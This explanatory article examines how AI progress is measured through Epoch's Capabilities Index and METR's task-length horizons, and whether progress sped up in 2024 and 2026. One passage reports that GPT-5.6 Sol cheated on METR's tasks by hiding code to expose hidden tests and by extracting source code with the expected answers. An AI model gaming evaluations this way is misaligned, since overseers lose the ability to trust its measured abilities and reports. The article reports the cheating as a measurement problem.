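Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, so hardly any can track the best models from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score based on its results on dozens of benchmarks, old and new. By this measure, the best models have improved almost twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as they did before. The faster pace continued in 2026, but there is no clear sign that progress sped up again.

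### How the index joins benchmarks

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They gave each benchmark its own steepness, or slope, in the S-curve formula:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has one ability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope.

An invented example shows how an overlap ties two tests together. Only Model A took both:

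| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 27% |
| Model B | not tested | 73% |

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model A's 88% on the easy test then gives it an ability of ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. A's 27% on the hard test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Model B's 73% on the hard test puts it one unit above that difficulty, so its ability is 4. The formula also predicts that B would score 98% on the easy test. Without A's score on the hard test, we couldn't compare B's ability with the easy test's difficulty.

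Three scores are enough here only because the example assumes the slopes. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A program searched for the 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes that best reproduced the scores. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models add little information about how the benchmarks compare. The program did not use release dates or training compute, so the method does not assume that later models are better.

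A benchmark's slope strongly affects how much a gain on it counts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, with ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. The two are equally difficult, but a model must improve by about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and by only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A large rise on ARC-AGI alone is therefore weaker evidence of general improvement than the same rise on WeirdML.

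Epoch still uses this formula but now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible abilities for each model. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so those two scores have no error range and every other model's range is relative to them. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, since a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about ability.

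### What is a point worth?

Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* points out. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this depends on the assumed S-curve because ability has no natural unit.

To give the scores a more concrete meaning, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both measures and used the others to check it:

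time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

On the paper's original ability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula converts these scores to time horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5. METR's own estimates, in data that Epoch AI published, were 5.4 and 137 minutes. The match is rough, but the combined score accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data.

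Because ability is in the exponent, adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. An increase of 0.19 doubles the time horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so a doubling corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch's FAQ rounds this to 5, which gives:

| ECI points gained a year | Doublings of task length a year | Doubling time | Yearly growth in task length |
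|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 | 7.5 months | ×3 |
| 15 | 3 | 4 months | ×8 |

A straight line on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth in task length. Task length accelerates on a logarithmic scale only if the ECI line gets steeper.

This link is less certain for the newest models. Both measures rose over the same years, and any two quantities that do so will tend to correlate. The formula is also based on models that could handle tasks of a few hours at most. GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points above GPT-5, which would imply a time horizon of about 24 hours, far beyond the range of that data.

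### The bend in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the record score from December 2021 to December 2025. It compared a single straight line with two lines that met at a break, and tried 5,000 dates for the break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. Epoch therefore compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, and both favoured the bend. If the two lines were equally likely to begin with, the BIC result implies odds of about 6 to 1 for the bent one, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% range was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024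 for its date.

Most of the doubt concerns the slower period. Only six of the 17 record scores come from before the break, and four of those belong to models from before 2023, which were tested on few of the benchmarks. The 90% range runs from 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5 and from 82 to 110 for Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021. In its newsletter, Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023.

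The early scores don't look much like steady growth of 8 points a year, either. Taken at face value, they rise from 104.0 for Gopher to 125.8 for GPT-4, or about 17 points a year. The record gained only 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4's release. So the 8-point average combines a fast rise, which may be partly measurement error, with a year of near-standstill. That year could mean that progress was slow until April 2024, or that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead and rivals needed a year to catch up. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, no later model has led the index for much more than three months. Epoch found that leaving out the models from before 2023 did not change its conclusions much, which is unsurprising because the standstill after GPT-4 stays in the data.

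The exact date of the bend is also doubtful. The analysis used a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024 with a score of 132.3. A later edition of the data has separate entries for the May version, at 127.2, and an improved September version, at 132.7. The analysis had apparently given the September model's score to the May one. This put a high score just after the supposed bend and may have made the estimated date earlier.

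Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, with a ratio of 1.95, but they used much of the same data, so this is not independent confirmation. In simulated histories without any acceleration, their method wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. Their threshold for detection was a doubling, and the real data fell just short.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data from 1 September 2026, grouped the models by type instead. The record for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, while the record for other models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The trend line for reasoning models also started nearly 5 points above the other, so their arrival brought a one-off gain as well as faster improvement.

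Non-reasoning models also sped up in 2024, which the 6-point average doesn't show. Their record score barely moved between GPT-4 and April 2024, then rose 10 points in less than 11 months, or about 11 points a year.

Together, these results make a speed-up in 2024 likely, but its size depends a lot on how one treats GPT-4. It is also unclear whether the change was sudden or gradual. Epoch's first analysis did not test a smooth exponential, though a report in April 2026 compared eight kinds of growth curve.

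### Was there another bend in 2026?

The table lists selected record holders. The older scores are from Epoch's analysis of the April 2024 break, and the newer ones are from its data of 1 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's score is from the page Epoch published on that model later that month.

| Model | Released | Older edition | Newer edition | 90% range (newer edition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
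| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
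| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | 167 | |

The record rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 16 points a year. It rose 20 points in the 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, or almost 18 points a year, but that period includes the one-off gain from the first reasoning models. From o1-mini, one of those models, to GPT-5, it rose about 15 points a year. None of these comparisons suggests a second speed-up.

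Progress can look faster when measured over a shorter interval. From Claude Fable 5 to Astra, the record rose at a rate of 19 points a year, but that rate is based on a gain of 4.5 points in 12 weeks. The gain is smaller than the range for Fable 5's score, which is more than 6 points wide.

A better test is to compare Astra with the trend that Epoch AI fitted to earlier reasoning models. The trend predicts a score of 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8 for a new record holder. Astra is less than 2 points above the trend line. The record holders from earlier in 2026 were also within 2 points of it, but Epoch AI included their scores when fitting the line.

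The test could have detected a doubling of the pace, to 28 points a year, at the start of 2026. The record would then have reached about 175 by September, well outside the range. If the pace had instead risen to 20 points a year, the record would have reached only 169, which the test could not distinguish from the old trend. A doubling that began in June would not have shown up by September either. The data therefore make a big speed-up in early 2026 unlikely, but a modest or very recent one is still possible.

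Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon then moved ahead on many benchmarks, and Anthropic soon responded with Claude Fable 5.2 in November, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports. Epoch's trend gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a range of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2's position can be roughly estimated from its results on individual benchmarks. It scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 51.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, against 41.4%. If those benchmarks have slopes between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the leads correspond to between 1 and 5 ECI points. That would put Fable 5.2 between 168 and 172, on the trend or a little above it.

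I wouldn't put much weight on this estimate, because the slopes are a guess and two benchmarks are too few for a proper score. On RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and Astra 29.8%, a lead that translates to at least 7 points under the same assumptions.

New records also come more often now, but in smaller steps. The Decoder counted 17 changes of lead since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. More frequent records don't necessarily mean faster progress. If four companies each raise the record by 2 points, it rises no faster than if one company raises it by 8 points over the same period.

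These results cover only released models. Companies may have better ones in-house, and Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, includes some unreleased models.

### Changing scores and uneven coverage

ECI scores can change even when the models do not. A new result can alter a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which affects the score of every model that took it. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave Epoch's scores as 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5. By September, they were 161.6 and 162.5. Opus 5's score had risen by the equivalent of about two months of progress on the trend, although the model had not changed.

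Re-estimation can also change which model leads. In the older edition, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2, but in the newer one GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead. A rate that combines scores from two editions therefore needs a margin of error. If re-estimation moved Astra's score by up to 2 points in either direction, the rate since GPT-5 would be between 14 and 18 points a year.

Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the available scores are on the flat part of the S-curve. This makes the difficulty estimates for these benchmarks especially uncertain, and Ho and colleagues think they are probably too high. The selection of benchmarks also changes. The paper used 38, Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41, and the edition mentioned in the previous section had 59. Epoch AI also says that it may revisit the fixed scores of 130 and 150, which could change every yearly rate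 by the same factor but would not change the ratio between an earlier and a later rate.

The index covers skills unevenly, and better data would not fix this. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Of the five benchmarks that Epoch ran itself, three test maths, one tests programming and one tests graduate-level science. Many of the same models took all five, so these tests do much to place models and benchmarks on a common scale. The full list is more varied and includes story-writing, video and common sense. But the method has no rule for how much each skill should count. If Epoch split a maths benchmark into two similar halves, maths would get more weight without any new questions.

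A single score also hides differences between companies' models. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models did better than the formula predicted, but they did worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An analysis by Burnham, which the paper cites, found that two factors explained most of the differences in benchmark scores. One was close to general ability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and maths. So coding and maths, which people often group together, do not always improve at the same rate.

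Epoch AI now publishes scores for individual fields too. It calculates them by keeping the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimating only the models' abilities, according to *Domain-specific ECI*. In July 2026, Opus 5 was 2 points behind Fable 5 overall but level with it in software engineering. These scores could show whether the 2024 speed-up was as large outside maths and coding, for skills that the benchmarks cover.

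## What do measurements of task length show?

METR's time horizons are easier to picture than a gain of ten ECI points because they are measured in human working time. At a 50% success rate, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The doubling time appears to have shortened around 2024. It is much harder to say whether it has shortened again since, because few of METR's tasks are still too difficult for the best models.

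### From human timings to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script from a list of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30. Software scores all the answers.

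The researchers then hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, timed them on the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For 21 tasks they had no human timings and estimated the length themselves.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. A program then fitted this curve to each model's results:

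success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the same S-curve that the ECI uses, except that the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the time people need, so nobody has to estimate it from the models' own scores. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

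Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6. The model should then succeed on 70% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 30% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 6 minutes, compared with 15 minutes if β were 1.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, and agents usually finish much faster. The person in the comparison is closer to a new freelancer than to an experienced employee. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on problems in METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

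### Results since GPT-4

The first five rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. The last column shows whether METR made each estimate before or after it corrected a mistake in March.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | before |
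| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min | before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min | before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5–66 h | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | beyond the reliable range | after |

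The mistake was a penalty on large values of β, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length for a strong model, so the newest models looked better than they should have. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the recent pace, so it makes little difference to the trend.

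Part of the rise came from models getting better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. Twelve of GPT-4's failures and two of o1's came from repeating an action that had not worked, although o1's failures were on harder tasks.

### How the start date changes the doubling time

The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's January 2026 update shows how much the answer depends on the models and tasks that go into the line:

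| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Yearly growth, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | ×3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | ×7 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | ×17 |

The line since 2019 uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in both columns, because METR did not rerun those models.

Moving the start of the trend line from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the doubling time, partly because there was little progress in the year after GPT-4. The March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have horizons of 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, and the ECI also shows a near-standstill. A line that starts in 2024 leaves out most of this flat stretch, which a line that starts in 2023 includes. The doubling time of 131 days since 2023 is therefore a safer description of the recent pace than the 89 days since 2024.

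Even that is faster than before. GPT-2 had a horizon of about 2 seconds in February 2019, and it took four years to reach GPT-4's 3.5 minutes, a doubling time of about 222 days. This early rate depends on a rough figure for GPT-2. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 METR note that whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 or 3 seconds makes little difference to the long-run trend. It matters more when comparing two periods, because the early doubling time would be 171 days with the first figure and 243 with the second, though both are still longer than 131 days.

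The choice of tasks matters about as much as the choice of dates. On the original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes. On the enlarged suite, GPT-4's horizon fell to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose to 214, which shortened the doubling time between the two models from about 187 days to 148. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it had no strict rule for selecting them.

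The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that task length has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold a year before 2024. At tenfold a year, task length doubles every 110 days, which is about halfway between METR's two recent figures.

### A constant chance of failure

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple account of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human minutes. If the failure rate is λ per minute, the chance of getting through t minutes is:

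success rate = exp(−λt)

With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of success falls to 50% at a task length of ln 2 / λ, or 0.693 / λ, which is the horizon. A failure rate of 1% a minute gives a horizon of 69 minutes, and halving the rate doubles the horizon to 139 minutes. If developers cut the failure rate by the same proportion every year, the horizon grows exponentially. Its doubling time shortens only if the yearly percentage cut gets larger.

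The 80% horizon is −ln 0.8 / λ, or 0.223 / λ. Dividing this by 0.693 / λ gives 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, whatever the failure rate.

Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit the simple account, which predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. On the original tasks, METR put the model's 80% horizon at 27 minutes, which is 9% of its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 is similar, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, or 10% of its 50% horizon.

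One possible explanation is that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has not failed in the first hour has usually understood the problem. Ord came to accept this explanation in 2026. The other is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, which gives a 50% horizon of 1 hour for half of the tasks and 24 hours for the other half. The combined 50% horizon is then 3 hours 25 minutes and the combined 80% horizon is 41 minutes, a ratio of only 20%. A wider gap between easy and hard tasks lowers the ratio further.

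*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the fitted curve alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of constant failure rates could have produced the curve. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, there would be far more mixed results.

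Zhao used such repeats to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. For the five leading models in METR's original data, the results are evidence against a rate that stays level or falls on average. With the enlarged suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao's method also relies on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. So differences between tasks are probably a large part of the explanation, but may not be all of it.

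For users, a low 80% horizon probably means that the model fails some quite short tasks almost every time, and running it again on those will not help much. The link between reliability and exponential growth still holds, however. If every task's failure rate halves, the whole curve stretches by a factor of two and the horizon still doubles, even when the tasks differ. If the rate falls during a task, halving it throughout lengthens the horizon even more. With the curves that one analyst cited by Zhao fitted to leading models, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2.

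### Why 2026 is hard to read

The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR has human timings for only five of them. By February 2026, METR was describing the suite as "nearly saturated" in a progress report. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, and the suite has very few that are long enough for the newest models.

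This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, the two ends are about 15 months of progress apart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether this acceleration was real. He quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

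The curve also behaves oddly when a model's horizon is near the length of the suite's longest tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. The formula treats such failures as almost impossible, so the program fitted a flatter curve to allow for them. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were strictly better. Other reasonable choices also lower the figure. Leaving out the public tasks gives 7 hours 11 minutes, and correcting for errors in the human times gives 7 hours 38 minutes. Both changes together give 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure, though METR considers the correction for errors very uncertain.

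Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with such attempts:

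| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as success | over 270 h | far beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes rewards something other than the skill the task is meant to test. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, more than any plausible change in the pace of progress could produce in a year.

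METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time for task length is roughly 3.6 months.

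If a working week is 40 hours, this is more than the 24 hours that Astra's ECI score implies, but by less than one doubling. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is much shorter than the seven months in the 2025 paper, but falls between the 89 and 131 days in the January table. On these second-hand figures, the fast pace continued through 2026 without a clear further acceleration.

### A second series from hacking tasks

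The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. It too finds that this length doubles within months, and by May 2026 the newest models could complete longer tasks than its earlier trend predicted. This is some evidence of a faster pace, since the institute runs its own tests.

The two series share some weaknesses, though. METR's suite also includes cybersecurity tasks, and both series use tasks with a clear measure of success, such as getting into a system. A chart can also make progress look slower than it was if it plots an early version's score at the model's launch date. Barry, who wrote METR's March analysis, notes that METR and the institute first tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was notably weaker than the one Anthropic launched on 7 April.

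### Do the tasks and timings bear the weight?

Many critics think METR's chart can't support the conclusions people draw from it. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR had only about three successful timings per task, from people recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts. METR also paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more, although there were bonuses for finishing quickly. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the task length frontier models could handle rose from one hour to four during 2025, a range that included only 14 of the original tasks.

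In response to the complaint about the number of tasks, a METR author quoted in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says the team made roughly the fewest that would give acceptable error bars. Kwa also concedes in his January note that the small suite has become a problem as models improve.

Witkin is right about the absolute numbers. METR itself estimates that most single timings are only within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and a different group of engineers could easily have produced horizons several times longer or shorter. But the doubling time is much less sensitive to these errors. If every timing is three times too long, so is every horizon, and the doubling time does not change. If the exaggeration grows steadily with length, so that the measured time is proportional to the true time raised to the power 1.2, all the doubling times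 are too short by a factor of 1.2, and 89 days should be 107 and 196 should be 235. The recent pace would still be faster than the old one by the same ratio.

An error can create a false acceleration only if it is worse for long tasks than for shorter ones. METR relies most on estimates for long tasks, and Kwa, crediting his colleague Tom Cunningham, says this could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025. At 89 days per doubling, the horizon doubles about 8.2 times in two years. But if the longest tasks were really half as long as METR thinks, the newest horizons would lose only about one doubling, and the doubling time would rise to about 101 days. It would take a far larger error to bring the doubling time back to seven months.

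Leaked answers could also inflate the newest scores. Witkin estimates that around a third of the longer tasks in the original suite had public solutions. In the enlarged suite, METR counts about 15% of tasks as public, and leaving them out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon drops by 40%, mostly because it did very well on four public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

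The tasks' lack of realism is a more serious problem. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic scorer. The agent works alone, its surroundings rarely change unless it changes them, and a single mistake seldom ruins the work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues reply that performance rose at a similar rate on both halves, so messiness lowered the scores without slowing the trend. This is a fair answer for the messiness in their tasks, but even the messier half was scored automatically, so the answer may not hold for work that can't be.

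For its November update, METR tested models on some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. These results show how far behind the models are on such work now, but measuring how quickly they are catching up will take repeated tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that growth is already slower on real research tasks than on METR's chart.

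Horizons also vary widely between fields. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR found roughly exponential growth in other fields too. But a study cited by Nguyen and Fithian found that, across a broad range of office tasks, the time people need hardly predicts whether AI will succeed.

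### Half the time is a low bar

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is useless for most work. When people said that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart, he replied that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required 80% or 95% success. An employer who can't easily check the output would not hand a job to an AI that fails half the time, and Kwa agrees that some jobs are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%.

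The threshold seems to matter less for the pace of progress. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. The similarity in doubling times is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve. If a model does better on very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model has not become worse at anything.

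METR has no reliable figures for 99% success, where Marcus's objection is hardest to answer. For Opus 4.5, METR's formula would give a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate would give about 4 minutes. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, to measure success at that level. Models may therefore have become much better at sometimes completing long tasks but only slightly better at almost always completing short ones.

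### Is every doubling the same size?

METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 models. Replacing the line with a flexible curve improved predictions of held-out results on all 12 of their measures.

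A half-hour task in the suite is not much harder for AI than a two-minute one, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could cast doubt on the apparent acceleration in 2024, when the best models' horizons grew from about 4 minutes to about 40. Almost all of that growth was in the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where a modest improvement could have produced a large jump in minutes.

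Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results makes it less likely that the bend in METR's chart is just a product of the flat stretch. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, those abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, so METR's straight-line method seems to have measured ability by accident. However, the ability scale rests on an assumed S-curve, as the ECI's does. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge the exponential growth. Their results do cast doubt on reading the minutes literally, since a model that METR puts at 10 minutes may have a true horizon well above or below that.

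Nobody has yet checked how difficulty rises with length for tasks that take people more than 30 hours. If difficulty again rises little with length among tasks that take weeks, time horizons could grow quickly with little gain in ability. If it rises steeply, they could stall while models keep improving.

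## Why did progress speed up in 2024, and can that last?

The ECI and METR's time horizons both began rising faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models came out. Those models may have sped up progress once, or they may have started a continuous acceleration. Either way, the faster pace can last only while developers keep expanding whatever drives it.

### Eight curves and four measures

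Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looks for acceleration in the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, mostly with data from 2023 onwards. In the table, y is the score, t is the time in years, and a program chooses the other numbers to fit the data.

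| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one bend | Two straight segments, or one | Changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
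| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as t approaches t₀ |

For METR's time horizons, y is the logarithm of the horizon, so the straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The exponential curve would mean that the doubling time shrinks by a fixed percentage each year.

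A curve with many adjustable numbers can match the past closely and still predict badly, so Epoch tested each curve on data it had held back. For the ECI, it fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in their predictions for later models. It then added the next model to the fitting data and repeated the test. The main measure was the average error over the six months after each cut-off.

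Epoch found strong evidence of a speed-up on three measures. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The main conclusions held when Epoch counted only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases. But on any one measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

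The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts. With two lines, the pace changes once and then holds steady, while the hyperbolic curve rises to infinity at a fixed date. The ECI record has since risen at about 16 points a year, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, without a second clear bend, which favours a single change of pace. But the two-line fit had an advantage, because Epoch specified which models were reasoning models. Nobody could have drawn the second line before such models existed, and the method cannot predict the next invention of that size.

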